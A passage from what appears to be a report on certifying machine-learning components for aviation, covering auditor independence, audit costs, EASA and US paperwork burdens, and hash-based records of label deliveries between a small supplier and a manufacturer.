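Luettig and colleagues had one person collect ADIMA's training and validation data, a second collect the test data, and a third collect data on cable length and temperature. The second person also did the implementation and analysis, and the group could not meet the independence requirements for levels A and B. A small developer may face the same problem. At a minimum, it should keep the test set under separate control, as described earlier, and ensure that no auditor reviews their own work.

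The five audit tests might take two auditors two weeks, or 20 person-days in total, plus a similar amount of the developer's time. Retraining one model on eight processors for five days uses 960 processor-hours, or about $2,900 at an assumed $3 an hour, so most of the cost is people's time. The developer could run all five tests before the first approval and every three years after that, and repeat the first and last tests every year.

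Paperwork can burden small companies even when their products are not very critical. Luettig and colleagues found that the number of EASA objectives differs only slightly between level A and level D. Selling in both Europe and the United States may add more paperwork. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without a common process, duplicated certification could make machine learning too expensive to use. Until such a process exists, they advise companies to design components that can meet the stricter of the European and US requirements.

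A labelling supplier with five employees can't run a separate quality team or a secure signing system. The manufacturer can do much of this work for it by hashing each delivery on arrival, keeping the log and re-marking the audit sample. But if the manufacturer holds the only record of what arrived, it could alter the labels later and blame the supplier. The supplier should therefore compute the root hash of each delivery before sending it and keep a copy, so that either company can prove what was delivered.
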